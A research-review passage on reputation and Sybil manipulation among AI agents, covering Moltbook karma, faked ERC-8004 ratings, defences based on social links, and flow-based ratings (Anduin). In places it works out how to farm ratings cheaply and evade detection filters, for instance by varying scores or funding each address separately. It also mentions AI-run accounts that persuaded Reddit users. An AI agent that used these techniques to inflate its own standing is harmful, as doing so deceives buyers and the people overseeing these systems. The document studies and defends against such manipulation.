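Word count was barely correlated with upvotes (0.063). Length is a crude measure of quality, but the scarcity of downvotes is clearer evidence that voting did little to filter posts. Downvotes on posts equalled 0.6 per cent of upvotes, whereas the researchers put them at 10 to 20 per cent of all votes on Reddit. Because karma on Moltbook could rise but almost never fall, an account farmer risked very little by posting rubbish.

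Agents seldom lost karma, even for harmful content. The researchers used a classifier to label toxic, manipulative and malicious contributions. The ten accounts that had written the most of these had received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 190 for the average author in the same data. The labels are approximate, but there is no sign in these figures that agents punished bad behaviour.

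Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the lack of votes to the instruction file, heartbeat.md, which agents worked through at every check-in. It included commenting as a step, but voting appeared only in a separate reference document, which recommended upvoting good posts. Agents followed the checklist and largely ignored the recommendation, which would explain why a post could attract thousands of comments and hardly any upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia also found that upvotes grow more slowly than the size of a discussion, unlike in human communities.

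Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the file to tell agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy", which happened to test this explanation. The share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. The same rewrite told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by almost half. The agents had evidently received the new file, so the missing step can only partly explain the lack of votes. Perhaps the agents seldom judged a comment worth an upvote, or took "genuinely enjoy" to mean that they could skip voting. The data cover only four days after the change, so voting may have picked up later.

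Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) note in *Let There Be Claws* that Moltbook's public data show how many votes each post received but not which accounts cast them. Outsiders therefore cannot separate the votes of ordinary agents from those of puppet accounts. But cheating on Moltbook would mostly add upvotes, so agents acting on their own probably voted even less than the totals suggest.

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for coordinated activity, defined as several agents acting on the same post or comment within minutes. Posts with such bursts drew about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without them, and appeared more often in the sampled feeds. A successful vote ring would produce this pattern, but a popular post can also attract many agents at once, especially when they all check in on a timer. The researchers warn that their labels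 are not confirmed cases and that the link may not be causal. The dataset is also of limited use for studying voting. It has a category for upvotes, but posts and comments seem to account for about 159,000 of its 162,024 timed records.

### What karma on Moltbook measures

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's karma means anything. In the Passau data, karma barely correlated with how much an agent posted and commented (r = 0.05) or how many followers it had (r = 0.001). Karma was also concentrated in a few accounts, with a Gini coefficient above 0.93 on a scale from 0, where every account holds the same amount, to 1, where one account holds everything. The median agent had one point. The top five accounts averaged ten posts each and together held 551,000 points, roughly a sixth of the total.

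In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (May 2026), Ting, Minetaki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers. They took this as evidence that karma is a "robust indicator of agent-native trust", because agents seemed to follow others with a record of approval. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), Chard, Ellerm and colleagues compared karma with the quality of what agents wrote and concluded that karma measures popularity.

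| | Zerhoudi and colleagues | Ting and colleagues | Chard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 108,490 agent profiles | Authors of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments | The 5,000 most active commenters |
| Compared karma with | Followers | Followers | A language model's rating of three comments per agent |
| Correlation | 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| What they took karma to be | A score with no link to quality | A sign of trust | A measure of popularity |

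Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap between 0.001 and 0.43. Ting and colleagues used an AI agent to collect their data and got less than a third of the 10,000 posts they wanted because Moltbook limits requests. They do not say how many agents their sample contains, but the average number of connections per agent (4.164) and the density of the network (0.011) imply only about 380, all active enough to appear in the sample. The Passau profiles include a very large number of agents with almost no karma and the few with suspiciously large totals.

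An ordinary correlation coefficient gives extreme values a lot of weight, so a handful of accounts with hundreds of thousands of points and hardly any followers can keep it near zero even when karma and followers rise together among everyone else. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to these accounts, but neither group reports one.

The same problem affects the Passau finding that karma is unrelated to activity. The typical agent in the Passau data had one point, while the typical agent among the 5,000 busiest commenters in the study by Chard and colleagues had more than 100. The figures come from different months, which may explain some of the difference, but very active agents still seem to collect more karma than the rest.

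Agents may also have changed how they follow one another. Until late February, Moltbook instructed them to follow others only rarely. The site then relaxed this advice, so follower counts may have carried more information by the time Ting and colleagues wrote their paper.

Even if the 0.43 figure is right for active agents, it does not show that they trust accounts with high karma. Moltbook ranks its feeds by score, so a popular post brings its author more readers, who can then upvote and follow that author. A principal with many puppet accounts could also have them upvote and follow the same agent. Ting and colleagues define karma as a measure of an agent's value and reliability, but they did not measure how reliable any agent was.

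Chard and colleagues came closer to doing so while testing a rating service for AI agents. They had a language model judge three comments from each of 5,000 agents against a written standard. About 73 per cent of the agents scored well and 10 per cent scored badly, mostly for low effort and self-promotion. Median karma was 117 in the low-scoring group and 116 in the high-scoring group. Medians are not sensitive to a few extreme accounts, so the objection to the Passau correlation does not apply here.

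Three comments per agent is a small sample, and random variation in them would hide a weak relationship. The ratings came from a model rather than from people, though a second model's ratings of 3,306 of the comments agreed closely with the first (r = 0.85). The study also judged only comments, while agents earn most of their upvotes from posts, and an agent that writes careless comments might still write good posts.

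In the Passau data, an agent's karma was the best predictor of whether its posts would get a response. Agents with more than 1,000 points got one on 95.8 per cent of their posts, while 40.4 per cent of all posts received a comment. This may be partly because agents that already attract attention gain karma from it. But if a high score itself makes posts more visible, farmed karma would be worth having on Moltbook, even though it is almost no guide to the quality of an agent's comments.

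## Ratings of AI agents in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating AI agents, meant to let an agent check how others have rated a stranger's agent before hiring it. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many independent computers keep in identical copies, so no single company can edit an entry or ban an account. The company behind Moltbook can reset logins and limit new accounts, but nobody has those powers over ERC-8004. Because the registry has no central operator, Douceur's proof about Sybil attacks applies to it far more directly than to Reddit or GitHub.

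### How agents register and collect ratings

Participants act through addresses, which work like account numbers. Anyone can create any number of them for free and without giving a name. Writing to the ledger costs a small fee, called gas, in the blockchain's own currency. A smart contract, a program stored on the ledger, enforces the registry's rules.

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant to hold reports from independent checkers, such as someone who reruns the agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live deployment of the Validation Registry. It studied the other two registries from launch to 13 May 2026 on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC), which grew out of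 the exchange Binance, and Base, a cheaper network that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

A rating consists of a number, optional tags that identify what the number measures, and an optional link to supporting evidence. The contract accepts ratings of an agent from any address except those of its owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this by rating from another address. The registry also has a standard function for transferring a registration to someone else, so an owner can sell an agent's registration along with its ratings.

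The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client before that client could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live in January 2026 has neither restriction. An agent could refuse authorisation to customers who seemed likely to complain, and an owner could always authorise their own spare addresses, but the requirement did stop strangers from attacking an agent's score.

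The standard does not define an official score. The contract will average an agent's ratings, but the caller has to specify which reviewers to include. This requirement is easy to meet without filtering anyone, because the contract will also supply a list of everyone who has rated the agent. According to the standard, unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. It leaves scoring, filtering reviewers and resisting such attacks to outside services. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard does not present the raw average as a trust signal, but they examine whether the ratings could serve as one anyway, and what an outside service would have to work with.

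### Mostly empty registrations

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that declared a service, and a declared service may not work. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC.

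Some platforms register agents in bulk for their users, so bulk registration is not necessarily a sign of fraud. An account associated with the platform Nookplot held 6,975 new registrations and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

Fewer than 5 per cent of the agents on Ethereum and BSC had a rating. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June, found that 95 per cent of agents had no reviewers and that agents seldom rated each other. Most ratings came from ordinary addresses, so OB-David suggested that the system may still be driven mainly by people, although scripts and agents can use ordinary addresses too.

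On Base, 56 per cent of agents had a rating, but 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a description file. It is hard to see what service their reviewers could have used.

These figures cover the registry's first few months. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 AI-agent identities by October.

### Ratings without a common scale

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score to be a usable trust signal. The ratings behind it must measure the same thing on the same scale. No one must be able to move the score at will with a few hostile ratings. Each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

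The ratings fail the condition about scale because the standard deliberately lets reviewers use the number for anything. Some reviewers record a mark out of 100, and others record a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Another 957 ratings were tagged "miner-vouch" and had the value 1, meaning yes. A program that reads every rating as a mark out of 100 would treat each of these endorsements as a score of 1 out of 100.

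Selecting ratings with a single tag helps only if reviewers all use that tag the same way. On Ethereum, the middle half of the ratings tagged "review" ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of five and others out of 100. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* proposes a convention for the tag "starred", in which one star is recorded as 20 and five stars as 100. The contract does not enforce such conventions.

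### How many ratings it takes to move an average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and its owner wants to lift the mean to a threshold *t* by adding *k* ratings of the highest value, *v*. The new mean has to satisfy

$$\frac{nm + kv}{n+k} \ge t$$

Solving for *k* and rounding up to a whole number gives

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(t-m)}{v-t} \right\rceil$$

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs 4 × 10 ÷ 10 = 4 ratings of 100 to reach a mean of 90. With 400 ratings, it would need 400. If ratings have an upper limit, a long record gives some protection, because the number of new ratings needed to move the mean grows with the number already there.

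ERC-8004 has no practical limit. The contract accepts any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so one rating can move the mean to any target τ:

$$v^* = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The agent with four ratings could reach a mean of 90 with a single rating of 130. A single rating could also erase a high score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. In statistical terms, the mean has a breakdown point of zero, because the share of bad ratings needed to distort it by any amount approaches zero as honest ratings accumulate.

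A service can easily reject a rating of −155,000 as absurd, but ratings of 100 from new addresses are harder to reject because they look like ordinary praise.

### Ratings without evidence of a transaction

A reviewer can attach proof of payment or a reference to a completed task, but the contract does not require or check either. Among ratings with a readable supporting file, 95.4 per cent on Ethereum, 100 per cent on BSC and 98.7 per cent on Base included neither.

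Some reviewers may have left the evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payments on Base. Many agents there charge through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever paid anyone with the type of payment x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

The other reviewers may have used a free service or paid in some other way, so their ratings are not necessarily fake. But a reader of the registry cannot tell these reviewers from those who never used the agent.

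### What manipulation costs and what it could gain

The median fee for leaving a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The median rated agent needed only one top rating to reach a score of 90, the researchers' example of a trust threshold, so these fees are also the median costs of reaching it. The median fee on Base is about a seventh of the two cents that sellers ask for an upvote on Reddit.

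In the earlier formula for farmed accounts, an address costs almost nothing to open, needs no history before it can rate, and has a survival rate of 100 per cent because nobody can ban it. Only the reviewer can revoke a rating, but others can attach a response, for example to mark the rating as spam.

To estimate the gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments that agents on Base had received. The median was $0.70 and the mean $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, so a fake rating would pay for itself if it brought in even one small job.

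The ratio is less informative than it looks because it leaves out every agent to which the researchers could trace no payments, and it compares the cost of a rating with an agent's total receipts rather than with the extra income from a better score. Nobody has shown how much extra income a better score brings, or whether buyers consult the scores at all. The receipt totals are also uncertain. They are too low in that they exclude payments held in escrow and payments to addresses shared by several agents, but they may include some transfers that only resemble x402 payments.

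Receipts are small, so the large number of ratings may come partly from operators who hope for a payout from a promotional scheme rather than for customers. On BSC, 83.3 per cent of the descriptions that the researchers collected from agents' web services concerned rewards and task farming.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new address has no money, so someone usually has to send it some before it can pay fees, and the ledger records who did. Xiong and colleagues found the address that first funded each reviewer and grouped reviewers who shared a first funder. If address A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, both B and C belong to A's group. Groups can span blockchains. The researchers treated everyone in such a group as part of a suspected Sybil attack, removed their ratings and recalculated the scores.

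| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in the remaining scores, main analysis | −7.0 | +10.3 | +9.0 |
| Median change in the remaining scores, appendix | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The last two rows differ because the paper contains two versions of the recalculation. The shares of agents left without ratings are also slightly different in the main analysis, at 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent.

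For some groups of reviewers, a single operator is by far the most likely explanation. On BSC, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74 per cent of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of the group's ratings gave a score of 70, and it wrote 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89 per cent of their scores were 100. The figures imply that all nine reviewers rated all three agents.

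### Who else the rule may flag

Exchanges are a serious problem for this method because they typically hold customers' money in a few of their own addresses and pay withdrawals from them. Two strangers who buy currency on the same exchange can therefore have the same first funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no exclusion for exchange addresses, which can look like ordinary users' addresses. The risk is probably highest on BSC and Base, given their links to Binance and Coinbase. Repeating the analysis without known exchange addresses would show how much they affect the results.

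A platform that gives new users a little currency for fees would cause the same error, because its users would share a funder even though they were independent customers.

The payment records suggest that some errors of this kind may have occurred. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and 669 of them cited a payment reference that led to a real transaction. In all but one of those cases, the money went to the escrow account of a marketplace where agents sell their work. The rule flagged 713 of the 770 ratings, so it must have flagged at least 612 that cited a real payment. That is 92.6 per cent, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues instead take the matching rates to show that a claimed proof means little, because a reviewer can write anything in that field.

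Some of these reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied a reference from the public ledger. Others may be real customers whom the rule flagged by mistake. Telling them apart would require checking who made each payment and who controlled the agent that received it.

The rule can also flag honest automated raters. A service that tests whether agents respond might use several addresses, fund them all from one account, and post similar scores for thousands of agents in a row. The researchers call this pattern a "queue sweep" and interpret it as automated reputation seeding. But common tags on Base include "contractrisk" and "counterparty", which suggest a risk-checking service, and under the later draft on Ethereum's site, "watch tower" services were expected to submit many ratings. A low score from such a service for an agent with no description file would be accurate.

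Such a service still should not count as 20 independent reviewers. Counting its group as one reviewer would correct for that and keep the information in its ratings. The study instead removed every flagged rating, so the share of agents left without ratings measures how many had been rated only by reviewers with shared funding, not how many had fake ratings.

The rule also misses some obvious Sybil attacks. In the study's clearest example from Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses never made another transaction. Because the rule excludes smart contracts as funders, the researchers had to find this group by tracing who had called the contract. An operator who knew about the rule could also evade it by funding each address from a different source, which would take more effort but leave no common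 funder.

### Why removing flagged ratings raised some scores

Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings should lower scores if those reviewers were mainly inflating them. On Ethereum, it lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents with a valid file and a declared service, according to the paper's appendix. Buyers would be most likely to consider these agents, so this is the study's best evidence of inflation that could mislead them.

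On BSC, removing the flagged ratings raised scores because the flagged reviewers had given lower ratings than the rest. Some may have been trying to damage competitors. But one group gave most agents a 70, which is an unlikely score to choose for either promoting or harming them and looks more like the output of an automated routine.

Differences in rating scales may also explain part of the rise in scores, especially on Base. Reviewers there left 2,946 ratings tagged "trade", all with the value 0, apparently as a yes-or-no flag. If the recalculation treated these as scores out of 100, removing them would raise an agent's average even if no reviewer had meant to criticise it. The changes in score are therefore weaker evidence than the counts of ratings and reviewers, which do not depend on how the values are interpreted.

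An agent's scores also differ between blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.05. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

### Robust averages and other repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. To address the problem of scale, they propose a public list that gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction. The contract would reject values outside the range. They also propose one standard tag for an overall rating.

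They would replace the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. They would also limit each reviewer's contribution, because one address on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The table shows how many new ratings an attacker would need under different rules. In the first example, all four existing ratings are 80.

| Scoring rule | To raise 4 ratings of 80 to a score of 90 | To lower 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9 to below 90 |
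|---|---|---|
| Mean, any value allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, values from 0 to 100 | 4 | 171 |
| Median, values from 0 to 100 | 4 | About 1,550 |

The median protects the agent with a long record much better than the mean does, but no robust average helps against an attacker who can cheaply supply most of the ratings. On Base, 1,550 ratings would cost only about $4.20 in fees, plus the cost of funding the extra addresses if each reviewer could rate only once. For the agent with four ratings, close to the average on Base, the median protects no better than a mean with limits, and four ratings cost about one cent.

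Other recommendations therefore aim to limit the supply of fake reviewers. The registry could cap the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder. This would be less severe than deleting their ratings, but customers of the same exchange would still share one cap. The registry could also require each rating to refer to a payment or completed task that the contract can check. This would exclude people who never dealt with the agent, but owners could still pay their own agents from another address and lose little more than the fees, so ratings derived from payments need a further defence.

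The researchers also suggest that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the money that depends on it. Reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputed the rating. Somebody would have to judge the disputes, which is awkward for a system designed to work without an authority. With median receipts of 70 cents, even a small deposit might also discourage honest customers from leaving a rating.

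Two further recommendations apply to the whole registry. The first is to adopt a standard test that separates working agents from reserved names, and to hide the reserved names from searches. The second is not to let agents carry their scores from one blockchain to another until each blockchain's ratings are reliable, because manipulation on the weakest one would otherwise spread to the rest.

### What has changed since

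The researchers shared their main findings with the standard's proposers and revised the paper after they replied. The October version still describes a contract that accepts almost any number from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. By June 2026, contributors to the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, had turned mainly to extending the Validation Registry. One argued that "Reputation should not become permission", meaning that a good record should not by itself authorise an agent to act.

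Outside services have begun filtering ratings, a task the standard left to them. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a website for browsing the registry, publishes its own score from 0 to 100. The score averages only ratings with approved tags and values between 0 and 100. If one agent accounts for more than 30 per cent of all ratings with a given tag, the site ignores that agent's ratings for the tag. It also cuts an agent's average by three quarters if 20 or more ratings are nearly identical. QuickNode added the last two filters to counter a pattern in which about 1,500 addresses each leave one perfect rating.

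On blockchains without a Validation Registry, the average rating makes up about 59 per cent of the final score. Another 24 per cent measures "sybil resistance", defined as the number of different reviewers divided by the number of ratings, and 18 per cent depends on how few ratings their authors have revoked. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Under this formula, the agent rated by the farm of 1,500 addresses would still score between 41 and 56, depending on which filter applied, and the site would label the score "high" confidence because the agent had more than 50 ratings. If 50 addresses instead used common tags and gave scores that varied slightly around 97, neither filter would apply. The agent would score about 98, also with high confidence, and the ratings would cost about 14 cents in fees on Base.

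Both farms score 100 out of 100 on the measure of Sybil resistance because each address left only one rating. An honest agent whose ten regular customers each left five ratings would score 20.

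## Ratings computed from a buyer's own payment history

Anyone can fake a rating in the ERC-8004 registry for a few cents or less, and filters for typical farming patterns fail once the farmer varies the pattern. Some researchers have therefore replaced the single score for everyone with separate ratings for each buyer, starting from the sellers or acquaintances that the buyer already trusts. An attacker can still create any number of accounts, but they don't affect the buyer's ratings until a link connects them to that trusted group.

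### Why one public score can be copied

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful rating formula can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants alike. Such a formula uses only the pattern of who rated whom, so swapping two participants' names changes nothing else. Vote counts and plain averages work this way, as does PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages by their links.

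In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. An attacker who ranks near the bottom creates one fake account for every real participant and repeats every real rating among the fakes. The network now has two identical halves, so the formula must give the fake copy of the top-rated participant the same score as the original. Through this copy, the attacker shares first place without having impressed any real person. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

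Some formulas that start from a chosen participant avoid the problem. If the scores start from a buyer, accounts in the copied network score zero because the buyer has no link to them. The attacker can also copy the buyer's account, but the real buyer's ratings still start from the real account.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) pointed out in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that Cheng and Friedman's standard is strict, because fake accounts must not improve the attacker's rank at all. They aimed only to limit the damage from fake accounts. They used a walk that follows links between accounts at random and occasionally restarts, and measured an account's reputation by the chance that the walk reaches it before restarting. If the walk can start at any account, an attacker with enough accounts can make most walks start at one of them, but opening more accounts gains the attacker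 nothing when walks start only from a fixed set of trusted accounts.

A marketplace that wants one ranking for everyone needs some other protection. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a global ranking of AI agents based on how often others choose them and how well they perform. Agents would sign their reports with permanent keys, and the marketplace would audit 1 to 5 per cent of the records. Reports from agents that were verified or had put down a deposit would count for more. The theorem does not rule this out, because the ranking no longer treats all agents alike, but someone has to audit the records and verify the agents.

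### Defences based on social links

Researchers first used trusted starting points to find fake accounts in social networks. SybilGuard, published in 2006, and successors such as SybilRank take short random walks along the friendship links between accounts. Prost describes their two assumptions, that honest users have many links to each other and that only a few links, called attack edges, join them to the fakes. If both hold, a short walk from an honest account seldom ends at a fake one. This stays true even if the attacker adds a million accounts and links them all together.

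The number of fakes that get through therefore depends on the number of attack edges. One successor to SybilGuard would let in 10 to 30 fake votes per attack edge in a network of a million users. SumUp, a vote-counting system, reduces this to about one.

AI-run accounts could make attack edges cheap. The Zurich researchers' accounts on r/ChangeMyView earned a delta for about every 13 comments, so at the half a cent per comment assumed earlier, each delta would have cost less than seven cents. If the forum had treated every delta as a trust link, the accounts' 137 deltas would have let in roughly 1,400 to 4,100 fake votes under the weaker system, but about 137 under SumUp. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test any such defence, and changing someone's mind once differs from becoming their friend.

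The damage would depend on what a platform accepts as a link. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that SybilGuard requires friends to share keys outside the system and to trust each other more than is typical on social networks. An account does not earn that kind of trust by posting good comments, so AI-run accounts probably do little to weaken the original design. But most people on Reddit or GitHub have never exchanged keys with anyone there. A platform would have to use follows, replies or merged code instead, and AI-run accounts can get all of these from real people.

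Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that some of these methods fail against attacks at the edge of a network, where honest users have few links. Attackers may therefore not need to win over well-connected users. AI agents might quickly collect links at the edge by replying helpfully to newcomers, though this is again an inference.

### How Anduin rates an unfamiliar provider

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same idea to payments instead of friendships. The research came from Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, and concerns AI agents that buy online services through x402, the payment protocol that many agents in the ERC-8004 registry also use.

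Anduin starts with the providers a buyer has already paid. Anyone else who has paid one of these known providers is a fellow customer. If a fellow customer has also paid a provider that is new to the buyer, that provider becomes a candidate for a rating. Every path to a candidate therefore has three links: from the buyer to a known provider, from that provider to a fellow customer, and from the fellow customer to the candidate. Each link has a capacity, which in the simplest version is the amount paid over the past 90 days.

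The candidate's rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to the candidate. If the links were pipes, this would be the most water that could run between them at once. On a single path, the narrowest pipe sets the limit. Several paths together can carry more, but paths that share a pipe share its capacity.

For example, suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $10. An attacker creates a fake customer, which pays that provider $2 and pays the attacker's own service $1,000. The rating of the attacker's service is

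$$\min(10,\ 2,\ 1000) = 2$$

The $1,000 moved between two of the attacker's own addresses, so it cost only a transaction fee, but it did not help. The $2 went to an honest provider, so the attacker lost it. Using 20 fake customers that pay ten cents each would produce the same rating and add fees. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who pays the buyer's known providers *m* dollars in total cannot get a rating above *m*, however many fake customers make the payments.

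Simpler rules lack this protection. If a rating counts a provider's customers, each fake customer costs the attacker one fee. Counting only fellow customers doubles that cost, because each fake must also make a payment, however small, to a known provider. Adding up what fellow customers spent is even worse, since one fake customer can pay the attacker any amount and get the money back.

### Three versions of the flow rating

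Ratings computed with plain maximum flow are hard to manipulate but are a poor basis for recommendations. A rating cannot exceed what the buyer has spent with known providers, and many candidates tie at that limit. Such ties occurred for 78 per cent of the buyers in Circle's test.

The researchers therefore tried two looser versions. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One fellow customer has paid that provider and the candidate $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. Plain maximum flow gives the candidate a rating of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's $4 link. The "summation" version lets each fellow customer use the full $4 separately, for a rating of 4 + 1 = 5. The "amplified" version doubles the $4 link to $8, because there are two fellow customers, and allows any split of the $8 between them, for a rating of 8.

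The limit of *m* dollars holds for all three versions. Only plain maximum flow also keeps the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending.

### Tests on x402 payments

Ramji's group collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March to August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers computed ratings from payments in the 90 days up to 21 June and then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days.

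Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days. Of those, 813 first paid a new provider that already had at least two customers, and only they could be included in the test. These 813 buyers, 0.6 per cent of the total, were unusually active, so the results may not apply to the rest.

The average buyer had 381 candidate providers. The table shows how often each rule ranked the buyer's chosen provider first. It also gives the estimated cost of lifting one fake provider to first place, or into the top 25, on the lists of all 813 buyers. The flow ratings count both payments and fees.

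| Rule | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version's score rose to 23.6 per cent when the researchers used the logarithm of the money paid instead. This is far better than usage ranking, but counting fellow customers, a simple form of collaborative filtering, scored only 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference of about three of the 813 buyers. On a second measure, the chance that a rule ranks the chosen provider above a random candidate, counting fellow customers did slightly better than any version of Anduin for which the researchers estimated attack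 costs.

Anduin's advantage is therefore that it is more expensive to manipulate. Taking first place on every list cost $8,259 under the amplified version, or 20 per cent of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total. Under collaborative filtering it cost $358, or 0.9 per cent.

Usage ranking looks the most secure in the table only because the most-used provider had a huge lead. A place in the top 25 cost $310. The paper defines usage as the number of different buyers, but the test apparently counted payments. The price of first place corresponds to 12.8 million fees, far more than the number of buyers in the data.

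The 23.6 per cent and 20 per cent figures also come from different settings. The researchers estimated attack costs only for the version that counts dollars and fees, which ranked the right provider first for 22.8 per cent of buyers. Logarithms reduce the weight of large payments, which helps an attacker who makes many small ones. With logarithms, an attacker could match the weight of an honest customer's $100 payment for about $6, including fees, by dividing the money among 20 fake customers.

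The settings in the paper that best predict buyers' choices seem to be the cheapest to fake. The most accurate setting counted the number of days on which a customer had paid a provider, and it ranked the right provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers. The researchers did not estimate the cost of attacking it because they could not put a price on waiting. But an attacker may not have to wait, because under the looser versions 100 fake customers who each pay once on the same day would count at least as much as one customer who returned on 100 days.

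### What an attacker would really pay

The 20 per cent figure is an average over buyers of very different sizes. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching the top of that buyer's list cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that amount. The attacker would profit if the buyer then spent more than $291 on a worthless service. For the 79 largest buyers together, the cost was $5,490, or 14.6 per cent of their spending. Small buyers are better protected relative to their spending, but they are also less attractive targets.

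An attacker may not need to rank first. If a buyer's software compares the top 25 candidates, reaching the top 25 on all 813 lists costs $554, or 1.3 per cent of the buyers' spending. Collaborative filtering is still cheaper to manipulate, at $50, but the gap is a factor of 11, down from 23 for first place.

The estimates also don't cover an attacker with several services. The fake customer in the earlier example could send $1,000 each to a second and a third service, and each would get a rating of 2 from the same $2 of real spending. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues identified this weakness in maximum flow generally in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021). No single fake can exceed the limit, but any number of them can each gain some reputation. Once an attacker has paid for first place on a buyer's list, filling the next nine places should cost little more than fees.

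An attacker who pays known providers may recover some of the money's worth by using or reselling their services. A company that already buys from popular providers could promote a fraudulent service using payments it would have made anyway.

### When the assumptions fail

Ramji and colleagues tested only simulated attacks, and they assumed in their proof that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. An attacker could break this assumption by first selling the buyer something useful. Suppose the buyer has paid such a service $1. Fake customers can then pay that service any amount, because the money returns to the attacker. With ten fake customers, the attacker could raise a second service's rating to 10 for about 34 cents in fees. Plain maximum flow would limit the rating to 1, so the looser versions lack this safeguard against a dishonest known provider.

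The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect real service, not manipulation. But a customer can pay for something that turns out not to work, and the ledger doesn't record whether it worked. For 51 per cent of buyer–provider pairs, the ledger contains only one payment, so a customer who was cheated and never came back looks the same as one who was satisfied and needed nothing more. When an honest customer is cheated in this way, the attacker's rating rises and the attacker makes a profit.

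Predicting what buyers do next is also different from finding good providers. If many buyers choose badly, a rating that predicts their choices will rank bad providers highly. The researchers removed payments from an address to itself, but payments between two addresses with the same owner may remain, so some of the behaviour they treated as honest may have been staged.

Newcomers have a harder time than under a public score. A buyer who has made no payments has no known providers, so they get no ratings. A new provider has no rating until one of the buyer's fellow customers has paid it, so a good service whose first customers come from outside that group stays unrated for that buyer. Even among the 813 active buyers, 9.3 per cent chose a provider not on their list of candidates. The researchers suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which requires them to trust whoever curates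 it.

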